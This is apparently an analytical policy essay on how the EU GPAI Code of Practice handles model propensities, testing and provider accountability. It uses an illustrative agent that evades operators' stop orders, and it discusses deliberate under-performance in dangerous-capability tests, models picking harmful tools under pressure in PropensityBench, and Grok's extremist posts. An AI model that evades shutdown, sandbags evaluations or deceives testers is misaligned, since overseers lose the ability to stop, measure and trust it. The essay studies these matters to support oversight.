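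Under the last condition, a known difference in propensities matters only if the company could reasonably foresee that it would materially increase the risk. The Code lists deception as a possible source of loss of control, so the laboratory could hardly argue that a fivefold rise in deception was immaterial to that risk. It might still use the shorter route for chemical weapons, because Appendix 2 applies to each risk separately.

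The condition on benchmarks does little to catch a deceptive model and may even help one qualify for lighter scrutiny. A higher score on an honesty benchmark normally means a more honest model, so a less honest successor would score lower and pass. The Code's definition of deception covers deliberate under-performance in tests of dangerous capabilities, which would also lower a successor's scores and help it pass.

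The word "known" also gives a provider some reason not to look for problems. This incentive is weakened by two requirements that still apply on the shorter route. The provider must test the model itself under Measure 3.2, and its comparison with the reference model must include a safety margin for uncertainties such as measurement errors. A provider that tested properly for loss of control would probably find the deception. But the shorter route removes the independent evaluators who might have found it if the provider's own tests did not. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

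### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk and to describe in the Framework how they have done so. Measure 8.1 includes an example arrangement that counts as compliance. The executives who run research or product development own the risk, meaning they manage it day to day. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and is responsible for risk assessments. This executive must not also run the activities that create the risk. An audit function assures the board or another independent body that the process is adequate, and a committee of that body oversees the whole arrangement. A small company may give the oversight role to one member of its board.

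In the example, the head of research is responsible for the problem with stop orders, because her team's exercises caused it. The chief risk officer's staff run the simulations and propose the safety margin. The auditors check that the staff followed the Framework, and the board committee questions the result. Commitment 8 doesn't specify who makes the final decision on whether to release the model. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include an account of how the company reached that decision, so the AI Office should learn it there.

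Measure 8.2 requires providers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters particularly for propensities, because measuring a behaviour that occurs once in 2,500 jobs may take many thousands of simulations. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, and its examples of good practice include using incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking and not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. The engineer who first noticed the evasions needs to be able to report them even if the launch date is close.

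The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8. It focuses on Measure 8.1 as the measure most in need of clarification. Its interpretation draws on the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law, the purpose of each measure, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that EU law should have practical effect. It also describes how the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Based on this analysis, it sets out priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

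Outside researchers look for a similar structure. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk.

Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for risks, not for their sources, and doesn't mention propensities. A signatory could therefore fill every role without making anyone specifically responsible for its model's propensities. In most companies that responsibility would presumably fall to the head of research, whose team trains the model.

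### Are capabilities the right basis for tiers?

One objection to capability-based tiers is that they undervalue propensities, since two models with equal abilities belong in the same tier even if only one ignores its operators. In the example, retraining cut the model's measured rate of evasion from 0.3% to 0.04% but left its tier unchanged. That change decided whether the laboratory could release the model, but only because the laboratory had chosen to include propensities in its criteria.

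Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. If a model completes a difficult task once, it has shown that it can. To show that it won't do something, a tester has to observe it repeatedly in many settings, and even then the result is uncertain. If a model obeyed 1,000 stop orders out of 1,000, its true rate of evasion could still be as high as about 0.3%, the rate that first worried the laboratory. Since the Code requires tiers to be measurable, it makes sense to base them on capabilities.

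Propensities are also easier to change than capabilities, so capabilities are a more stable basis for deciding how much protection a model needs. A customer may be able to undo months of training with a short fine-tuning run, and Measure 5.1 lists fine-tuning attacks among the pressures that safeguards should withstand. A company that put a model in a lower tier because it behaved well in tests would be relying on behaviour that its first customer might remove.

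This is a good argument against lowering a model's tier because it behaves well, but it doesn't justify ignoring bad behaviour. Two evasions in 5,000 runs are weak evidence that a model is safe, but a model that evades one stop order in fifty clearly has a problem, even if the exact rate is hard to measure. The Code allows a signatory to use propensity results only to move a model into a stricter tier, never a looser one. That would suit loss-of-control risk better than tiers based on capability alone.

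The laboratory didn't do this. It used a low rate of evasion to justify releasing a Tier 2 model, so its decision depends on the model behaving as it did in the simulations. It could have relied less on the model's propensities by giving the model only temporary passwords that the customer's staff could cancel. Cancelling them would stop the job even if the model tried to continue, unless it had obtained other passwords.

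## Does the Code treat a propensity as a property of the model, whatever the deployment?

The laboratory released its server-management model after the model evaded only two of 5,000 simulated stop orders. It ran those simulations with its own standing instructions, on servers set up for the test. Customers will write other instructions and connect other tools, and the model may then behave differently. If it does, the laboratory's figure of 0.04% might have been wrong, right only for the test conditions, or right about the model but irrelevant to what a customer has built. Which of these is correct depends on whether a propensity belongs to the model itself or to the model in a particular deployment, and no provision of the Code settles that directly.

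### Three questions

People can mean three things when they ask whether a bad tendency is "the model's". They may be asking whether it belongs to the trained network alone, the network together with its instructions, or the whole product. They may be asking in which settings it has to appear before it counts. Or they may be asking who has to answer for it.

A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive a fall. Fragility is a property of the glass, but whether the glass breaks depends on the foam and the floor, and whether the shop or the courier pays for it depends on their contract.

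Some people have an interest in treating the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. For example, a provider might argue that a tendency that appeared only under a customer's instructions isn't the model's, and is therefore the customer's responsibility. An official might argue that because the Code refers to the model's propensities, a provider that reports a low rate has promised a low rate everywhere.

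### The case that a propensity is fixed in the model

In Appendix 1.3.2, Samwald and colleagues define propensities as inclinations or tendencies "of a model", without mentioning circumstances. Those appear in the next list, Appendix 1.3.3, which covers model configurations, model properties and the context in which a provider makes the model available. Its thirteen entries include the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment that the model might affect. If a propensity already included the model's surroundings, a signatory analysing the sources of a risk would count those surroundings twice.

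Appendix 1.3.3 also refers to applications that don't match a model's propensities, which implies that the model has those propensities before anyone builds the application.

The timing of the Model Report is further evidence that the Code treats a propensity as a property of the model. A signatory normally has to describe its model's propensities to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, when outside integrators may not have built anything with it yet. It would struggle to report a property that existed only in finished products. The shorter route for similar models also requires a signatory to compare the propensities of two models, which is fairly simple if each model has one set but very hard if each has a different set in every product.

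The Code also binds only model providers, and it seems natural to hold them accountable for something they control. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act as a whole has a similar outlook, since it regulates discrete artefacts and rests on the tacit assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable over time. They mean this as a criticism, but the Code is supposed to help providers follow that Act. Treating a propensity as a property of the model is also practical, because the AI Office can read one description per model but not one per product.

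### The case that it depends on the setting

The phrase "of a model" is only weak evidence that the Code treats a propensity as independent of deployment. Measure 3.2 also refers to the model's affordances and effects, and a model's effects depend on how people use it. The two appendices also don't neatly separate what is inside the model from what is outside it. Appendix 1.3.3 includes poor explainability and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails, which are largely properties of the model as its developer trained it.

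Several provisions make the deployment setting part of the assessment. Recital (b) covers the system architecture and the computing resources available when the model runs, as well as the foreseeable software around the model. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to explain the signatory's uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in the model's use or integrations is one example of a change that can require updating the report.

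A defender of fixed propensities can accept all of this. Recital (b) includes these factors because they matter to the model's effects, for example by influencing whether safeguards work. The bank's mailing tool fits that explanation, since it lets the same tendency to mislead reach more savers. These provisions show that risk depends on the setting, which hardly anyone disputes.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with the view that a propensity stays fixed across deployments. The glossary defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects so that testers can measure the "full range" that "can likely be attained". The suggested techniques include prompt engineering and changing the model's tools. Looking for a range of propensities this way makes sense only if the model's tendencies vary with its prompts and tools.

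Measure 7.6 mentions changes in a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". New tools and extra computing power don't change the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to any input. If a new tool can change a propensity, then the propensity doesn't depend on the weights alone. But the measure groups changes in capabilities, propensities and affordances together, so the drafters may have been thinking only of affordances when they mentioned tools.

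At least one propensity on the Code's list can't appear equally in every setting. The clearest evidence is deception, which in the Code includes deliberate under-performance in tests, because a model that does this behaves differently in tests than elsewhere. Lawlessness can also be judged only in a particular setting, because a tester has to compare the model with a "similarly situated" person. For example, a remark about a share price could be harmless from a model assisting a novelist but a breach of duty from one assisting a financial adviser.

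*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) studies how well public benchmarks cover the Code's categories. Its summary takes the contextual view, describing capabilities as "context-independent" and propensities as what a model is likely to do "in certain situations". The Code doesn't distinguish the two this way. Its passages on elicitation and on changes after release apply to capabilities as much as to propensities.

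Experiments can't easily settle this question. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. With newer models and better oversight, the system did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Its tendency to be generous may have changed with the setting, or it may have stayed the same while the journalists pushed harder. We can't tell which from the losses alone, and a provider investigating a customer's complaint would have the same difficulty.

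### One model under two system prompts

A hosting company buys access to the laboratory's model and writes its own system prompt, which says that unfinished maintenance costs customers money and that the model must never abandon a job. When the laboratory repeats its simulations with this prompt, the model evades 60 of 5,000 stop orders (1.2%), compared with 0.04% under the laboratory's own prompt. The weights are identical in both tests. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

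The model's 0.04% rate of evading stop orders depends on the laboratory's prompt, just as its 1.2% rate depends on the hosting company's. The model has no natural behaviour that a tester could observe without any input. This undermines the simplest version of the fixed view, on which 0.04% is the model's real propensity and the hosting company has interfered with it. A better version is that the model has a single pattern of responses, which includes both rates. This pattern belongs to the weights, but it covers every possible prompt, so no provider could describe it in full.

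Small changes in the wording of a user's question, which providers control even less than the system prompt, can also change a model's answer. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that xAI's Grok 4 gave a more detailed answer with a wider range of sources when a question used "Who should one" instead of "Who do you".

The Code provides some support for treating a changed system prompt as a new version of the model, as a changed propensity or as a changed context.

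| The new prompt counts as | Basis in the Code | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The glossary says one model can have many versions, "such as" versions with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards | The Model Report must describe the versions on the market and the differences in their risks |
| A changed propensity | Measure 7.6 lists changed propensities, and some of its examples of what can cause a change leave the weights alone | The signatory must update the report if the change materially undermines its case for accepting the risk |
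| A changed context | Appendix 1.3.3 covers configurations and context, and Measure 7.6 covers changed use and integrations | As for a changed propensity |

The classifications overlap. A system prompt is always part of the model's configuration. If it also contains safety instructions, removing them produces a version with fewer safeguards. Under the glossary, references to the model generally include its most advanced versions with limited or no safeguards, as well as its widely used versions. A prompt that only gives the assistant a name and a friendly tone would hardly create a new version in any useful sense. The hosting company's prompt falls in between, because it removes no safeguard but gives the model a reason to ignore one.

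The classification makes little difference to the duty to update the report. The situations in Measure 7.6 are only examples, and the test is whether the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The laboratory had set a limit of 0.5%, including a safety margin, and the measured rate of 1.2% exceeds it.

Whether a change counts as a change to the model or to its context affects timing. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the signatory must finish the full assessment before it releases the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. A provider that rewrites its default prompt every week would therefore prefer to call each rewrite a change of context. But signatories should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which counts against that label when the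 new prompt weakens a safeguard. The hosting company's prompt is different because the laboratory didn't write it and may never see it. Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to document how its model is integrated into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

The label could also affect the reports that signatories must provide every six months on their most capable models. They can skip these if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, and the exemption doesn't mention use or integrations. A provider that thought propensities were fixed in the weights might claim the exemption even though its customers were now using the model quite differently. It would still have to update the report if the new uses undermined its case for accepting the risks.

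### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which was "independent of the underlying language model" (iHeart, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The update was active for 16 hours.

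xAI's statement places the faulty code upstream of the bot, though people have summarised it as upstream of the model. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, the company said the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. In another part of the statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, xAI says it ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time, to find which of the bot's instructions had caused the behaviour. One of the lines it identified told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The faulty code had apparently supplied instructions to the model, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company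 xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the cause as an outdated instruction in the system prompt.

If xAI's account is right, this was a real-life case of the two-prompt test, with the same model behaving very differently under new instructions. The ablations are reasonable evidence that the instructions caused the change on 8 July, but they are poor evidence that the posts were independent of the model, because they kept the model the same. To measure the model's contribution, engineers would have to give the same instructions to several models. If another model matched the casual tone of an extremist post without adopting its opinions, that would show that part of the explanation lay in Grok.

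There are other reasons to doubt xAI's explanation. Before xAI apologised, Czopek (2025) judged in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training had probably contributed along with its instructions. The Decoder called the explanation a flimsy excuse and pointed out that outsiders could not check it, because xAI had published its system prompts but very little about training. The revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them with evidence, so xAI evidently didn't think that such an instruction was enough by itself to produce the posts.

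A few days later, in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July, xAI explained a different problem. It said that when people asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. The company didn't blame any instruction for this, and The Decoder reported that xAI intended to correct the behaviour in the model itself. The immediate remedy, however, was a new line in the system prompt that told Grok to rely on independent analysis. xAI edited the prompt in both cases, although it had attributed only the first problem to the prompt and the second to the model's own reasoning, so where a company fixes a fault is weak evidence of where the fault lies.

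The Code didn't apply to the posts. The Commission published it two days later, and xAI announced only on 31 July that it would sign the Safety and Security Chapter (Outlook Business, 2025). The posts might not have amounted to a systemic risk anyway, since much weaker models can also produce hateful content.

If the same thing happened now with a model that the Code covers, the provider would still be within the Code's scope even if it blamed the prompt, which it would have written itself. Under Measure 7.1, the AI Office should already have the system prompt. Measure 3.5 requires signatories that run AI systems built on their own models to monitor the model as part of those systems. If the posts led to a serious incident, the provider would have to analyse the root cause in its report, including the inputs that contributed to the model's outputs.

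The authorities dealt with the posts partly through other rules. Poland's digital minister asked the Commission to investigate under the EU's rules for online platforms, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025). Kolodny, in *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*, reports that the EU called in xAI representatives the following week. Platform rules apply to the service that spreads the content, so an investigator probably wouldn't have to decide how much the model had contributed.

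### What the provider vouches for

The interpretation that fits the most provisions is that a propensity belongs to the model, but the provider's claims about it hold only for foreseeable uses and under stated conditions. The laboratory's model has a tendency to evade stop orders, which varies in strength with the instructions the model receives. The laboratory answers for its claim that the tendency is weak enough under the instructions it tested and any others it could reasonably foresee.

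Measure 7.2 gives the most direct support for the view that a propensity depends on deployment. It requires signatories to justify why the risks are acceptable and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". Measure 7.3 also requires them to state the assumptions about use and integration, and to explain how the model's scores compare across versions and evaluation settings. That comparison would make little sense if a provider could expect the same score everywhere. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the model's expected use context during elicitation, and the next section discusses the practical difficulties of doing so.

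Some officials take a similar view. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue that a risk typically depends on both the model and its context, such as platform integration, so an evaluation must consider both to be informative. Several of them work at the AI Office, although they write in a personal capacity. They discuss risk evaluation in general, so they don't say what a propensity is.

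The passages that describe propensities directly give the middle reading less support. The definition in Appendix 1.3.2 doesn't mention conditions. Measure 7.1 requires a high-level description of the model's propensities but doesn't require it to say when they appear. A signatory could write on page 3 that its model rarely resists being stopped and give the prompt it used in testing on page 90. That would meet both requirements on paper, but an official who read only page 3 would be misled. The Code never states the middle reading, which is an inference from how the measures work together.

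The Code requires the risks stemming from the model to be acceptable before the model goes on sale, which limits how narrowly a provider can state the conditions for its justification. Suppose the laboratory says that its justification holds only for its own default prompt, but expects customers to replace that prompt. It then expects its own justification to fail, and would have to do something about that, for instance by retraining the model, testing it under more prompts or changing the licence.

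The limit is what a signatory can reasonably foresee, which may be much wider than what it intends or allows. An operations manager could easily write an instruction never to abandon a job, so the laboratory could hardly call it unforeseeable. Appendix 1.3.3 lists inappropriate use as a possible source of systemic risk, so the laboratory would have to analyse the instruction even if it considered it inappropriate.

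Whether a provider must answer for a tendency is a separate question from whether the tendency belongs to the model. Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers systemic risks from the development, the placing on the market "or the use" of a model. A provider must therefore assess systemic risks that come from the model's surroundings as well as from its weights. If the laboratory could prove that the hosting company's prompt alone caused the evasions, it would still have to assess the risk that customers write such prompts. It might have a good argument about who should pay for the damage, but the Code doesn't deal with that.

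The Code requires signatories to use "appropriate" scenarios, run tests that match the expected use, and consider integrations they know about. It doesn't require them to prove that a model behaves well in every context, test every prompt, or monitor every product that other companies build. Mougan and colleagues give a legal reason for these limits. They argue that regulators' duty under EU law to act proportionately encourages regulators to choose specific cases that are representative of a much wider range. Gardhouse and colleagues give a practical reason, that a model provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the model with particular tools in a particular environment.

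Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that risk management for AI agents has to continue after deployment. The Code partly provides for this through monitoring and updates, but it relies on the provider to notice changes. In the hosting company's case, the provider might find out only after a customer's servers had gone down.

### The Model Report and the safety case

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long had to make claims of this limited kind, often using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the hosting company, the main claim might be that its staff can always stop the agent on its own servers. Three smaller claims would support it: the agent obeys stop orders almost every time, somebody notices within minutes if it doesn't, and staff can then cancel its passwords.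 Each would have its own evidence, and the document would specify the servers, the tools and the system prompt.

Much of this has an equivalent in the Model Report. The signatory must provide a detailed justification, the evaluation results, its assumptions about use, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and updates when something undermines it. A signatory could write its justification as a safety case, which would fit the wording of Measure 7.2 quite well.

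A safety case usually concerns one system in one place, while a Model Report covers several versions of a model and every use the provider expects. The Code also doesn't require the signatory to connect each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. The laboratory could report its 0.04% in one chapter and its reasons for accepting the risk in another, and leave the AI Office to work out how much the reasons depend on the figure. In some industries a regulator has to accept the safety case before operations begin, but a signatory only has to give the AI Office its Model Report and can start selling the model without waiting for approval.

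The laboratory couldn't write a full safety case for the hosting company because it doesn't know who watches the servers at night or how quickly they can cancel a password. The hosting company knows these things and could use the laboratory's test results in its own safety case. But the laboratory ran those tests with its own prompt. The model evaded stop orders thirty times as often under the hosting company's prompt, so a safety case that relied on the laboratory's 0.04% rate would be wrong.

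## Can a provider measure a propensity well enough to vouch for it?

A provider can vouch for a rate such as the laboratory's 0.04% only if its tests fairly represent how the model behaves outside them. Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for tests in the full assessment that a signatory completes before release. The lighter tests during development need not meet that standard.

### What Appendix 3 demands

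In Appendix 3.1, Samwald and colleagues require every evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary explains all three.

Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. The glossary's examples include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, inspecting individual runs, and repeating the test with different prompts and environments. If a bug in the laboratory's simulated servers had sometimes ended a job by itself, the laboratory would have counted some disobedient runs as obedient, and its figure would lack internal validity.

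External validity, the harder requirement, means that the results are calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A signatory may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. This is fairly undemanding, because a laboratory could describe exactly how its simulated servers differ from a customer's without knowing whether the differences affect the model's behaviour.

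A test is reproducible if someone who repeats it with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results, so even an unrepresentative test can be reproducible.

The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official would learn very little about a rare behaviour from these. The laboratory's retrained model evaded two stop orders in 5,000, so five random runs would include an evasion in about one report in 500. The Code partly solves this by requiring signatories to add any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which would surely include both evasions.

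Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the technical work of bringing out what a model can do or tends to do. Signatories must minimise the risk that a test brings out too little or that the model deceives its testers. They must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in their risk scenarios. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including the surrounding software and tools.

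That expected context is wider than a signatory's own plans. It includes integrations that other companies currently use for similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't exclude a similar use of its own model. For example, if a signatory knows that a rival's model maintains servers overnight with no staff on duty, it would have to test its own model on unattended night shifts too, unless it could rule that use out.

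### Pushing a model and watching it

Elicitation comes from capability testing, where testers are clearly right to push a model hard. If a model can break into a server only with a good prompt and a lot of computing time, a tester who gives it neither will underestimate it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers report, is about capabilities. One entry, for example, covers flexible computing limits in cyber tests.

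A propensity is what a model tends to do without being pushed to do it. The Code nevertheless calls for testers to "enhance" propensities too, which, taken literally, would spoil the measurement. Suppose a tester tells the laboratory's model to ignore every stop order, and it ignores 70 in 100. The tester has learned that the model can ignore stop orders and usually will if told to, but not how often it would ignore one when its instructions don't mention stop orders.

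The two matching requirements therefore suit different propensities. A tester checking whether the model refuses to help an attacker should push as hard as the attacker would, because the test is meant to measure resistance to that pressure. A test of whether the model keeps working after a legitimate operator has told it to stop may have no attacker to match, so it has to rely mostly on matching the expected use context.

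But normal use also puts pressure on a model, because customers have deadlines and write instructions like the hosting company's. A test that leaves these out to keep the model "unpushed" would measure its behaviour under conditions that few customers work under. A reasonable dividing line is whether the expected users would supply the same motive as the tester.

The Code doesn't distinguish between what a model does in expected use and what it does under deliberate pressure, but its reporting rules allow the distinction. Measure 7.3 requires signatories to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. A signatory could report its results for expected use and deliberate pressure separately, and merging them would mislead the AI Office.

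### Averages and worst cases

Even when no one deliberately pushes a model, its rate can vary widely between settings. Suppose the laboratory now tests its model in three settings and estimates how many of its customers' 100,000 yearly stop orders fall into each. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Setting | Share of stop orders | Evasion rate | Evasions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own instructions | 90% | 0.04% | 36 |
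| Instructions never to abandon a job | 8% | 1.2% | 96 |
| The same instructions, with a deadline an hour away | 2% | 5% | 100 |
| All settings | 100% | 0.23% | 232 |

The average evasion rate is 0.23%, which stays under the laboratory's 0.5% limit even when doubled as a safety margin. The worst-case rate is 5%, ten times the limit. It occurs in the rarest setting, which accounts for 2% of the orders and 43% of the evasions.

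The average also depends on the customers. If the shares changed to 60%, 30% and 10%, the average would rise to 0.88% even though the model hadn't changed. The worst case would stay the same, but it doesn't measure how often the setting occurs.

Which figure matters more depends on the harm. The average is the better guide for many small harms that add up, such as jobs that run a few minutes too long. It is less useful for loss of control, where a single evasion might do most of the damage. The settings where a model behaves badly may also be those where the stakes are high. An electricity company, for example, is most likely to be working against a deadline during a power cut.

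A second kind of worst case counts only the model's worst response to each test item. Suppose testers put 100 requests to a model in five wordings each, and it misbehaves in 20 of the 500 runs. The average rate is 4%. If the 20 failures fall on 20 different requests, the worst-case rate is 20%. If they fall on four requests that fail in every wording, the worst-case rate is also 4%. The gap between the two rates shows how much the model's behaviour depends on the wording.

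The worst-case rate also depends on how many wordings the testers try. A model that misbehaves at random in 4% of runs has about an 18% chance of misbehaving at least once in five attempts, and about a 56% chance in twenty. A worst-case rate therefore means little unless the provider also reports the number of attempts.

### What 18 models did when the wording and setting changed

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public index around the Code's four specified risks. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and tested 18 models on each item in several forms. One form used the published wording, which they left out of the final score because models may have seen it in training. Others changed the phrasing, formality or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. The rest placed the request in a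 simulated workplace, with a system prompt, documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish the task.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The average covers the reworded and simulated versions, while the worst case keeps only the lowest score for each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages.

| Model | Published wording | Simulated workplace | Average | Worst case |
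|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.4 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Some drop from the average to the worst case was inevitable, since a minimum can't be higher than an average. The differences between models are more informative, because every model was tested on the same number of versions. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B have practically the same average, but Llama's worst case is more than 14 points lower. An official who saw only the averages would think the two models were equally safe.

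Seven of the 18 models scored better in the simulated workplace than with the published wording, and eleven scored worse. The changes ranged from a gain of about 8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to a loss of about 21 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. So no single correction turns a benchmark score into an estimate of behaviour in use. A provider that doubled its measured rate, as the laboratory did, would be too cautious for some models and not nearly cautious enough for others.

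A human checker compared 96 of the index's rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For harmful manipulation the share was only 67%, so some of the change in scores on that risk may come from changes to the questions. Language models did most of the grading, although they agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that generated scenarios can't reproduce the full range of real deployments, and that benchmarks cover some risks better than others.

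Many of the items are harmful requests, such as one for an AI that would spread propaganda, so the index is stronger evidence about refusal than about unprompted behaviour. The dashboard also lets users choose how much weight to give a model's capability. Emmerson and colleagues treat the score with that weight at zero as a measure of "pure model propensity for harm", which is generous given how much the score changes with the setting.

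### Which propensities the public benchmarks cover

A provider that didn't want to build its own tests would find few existing ones for most of the propensities on the Code's list. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities they test. They merged the Code's two misalignment entries, leaving nine propensities, and a question could count towards more than one.

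| Propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Deploying capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Goal-pursuing, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking | 15 |
| Colluding with other AI | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | 0 |

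The large question counts overstate how well these propensities are covered. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination even if the model didn't know the answer. One benchmark supplies 96% of the bias questions. The misalignment questions mostly test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model that knows them can still ignore its operator.

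The propensities most relevant to loss of control are among the least covered, with 15 questions on power-seeking and related behaviour. Of the four specified risks, these benchmarks cover loss of control worst.

Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that large developers commonly cite in public, and they note that developers also commission more specialised tests, often confidentially. Their August 2025 study therefore shows only that the standard public benchmarks of that time couldn't support a claim about most propensities, not that nobody could test them.

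### Tests built for propensities

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure propensities. It gives a model a task and two simulated tools that would both complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explain that the tools achieve the same result and warn the model not to use the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while the testers apply one of six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time, money or other resources. Combining 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks, which cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself).

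Either tool would do the job, so the choice between them reflects the model's inclination more than its skill. This separation of propensity from capability is the design's main strength. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases, the highest rate among the models tested. Every model that Sehwag and colleagues highlight chose the harmful tool much more often under high pressure than under none.

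The tool's name had a more surprising effect. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when its name revealed its purpose and in 59.3% when its name sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the warning about its consequences were the same. A laboratory that tested only the revealing name would underestimate the rate almost fourfold for a customer whose tools have harmless-sounding names, as most tools do.

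The 79.0% comes from tasks in which the safe route always fails and a harmful route is always available, so it doesn't estimate how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause harm in use. Most jobs at the hosting company would have neither feature. But safe tools do fail at real companies, and a provider that saw a result like this would have good reason to look at what its model does when they fail.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, criticise single scores of this sort because they depend on the mix of situations in the benchmark. They borrow a method from psychological testing, which estimates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they get right. More ability is always better, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a server agent that ignores stop orders is dangerous, but one that stops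 whenever a file name contains the word "stop" is useless.

In their model, each task therefore has an ideal band, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*, and the system has a position θ on the same scale. The probability that it succeeds is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The term with *l* is small if θ is too low, and the term with *u* is small if θ is too high. The number *a* sets how steeply the probability falls at the edges, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. In one example, the system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The band for this choice runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the basic setting for steepness, a system at −1, the middle of the band, would choose correctly every time. A system at 1 would choose correctly about 54% of the time, and one at 3, which nearly always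 takes the certain $10, only about 4%.

Once testers know the bands for many tasks, they can find the θ that best explains a system's successes and failures, and use it to predict what the system will do on new tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that combining propensities with capabilities improved the predictions. If this holds up more widely, it would partly address the problem of external validity, because a provider could measure θ in the laboratory, work out the band that a customer's tasks require, and predict how the model would do on them.

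So far they have tried it on six families of models and four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Only the last is close to anything on the Code's list. They also used system prompts to push the models' traits up and down and measured the shift, so θ describes a model under particular instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers scoring guides and test items for further propensities, and also uses system prompts to move a model along a seven-point scale. A provider would therefore have to estimate θ again for each kind of system prompt, which is still much less work than testing every customer's product.

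### When the model suspects a test

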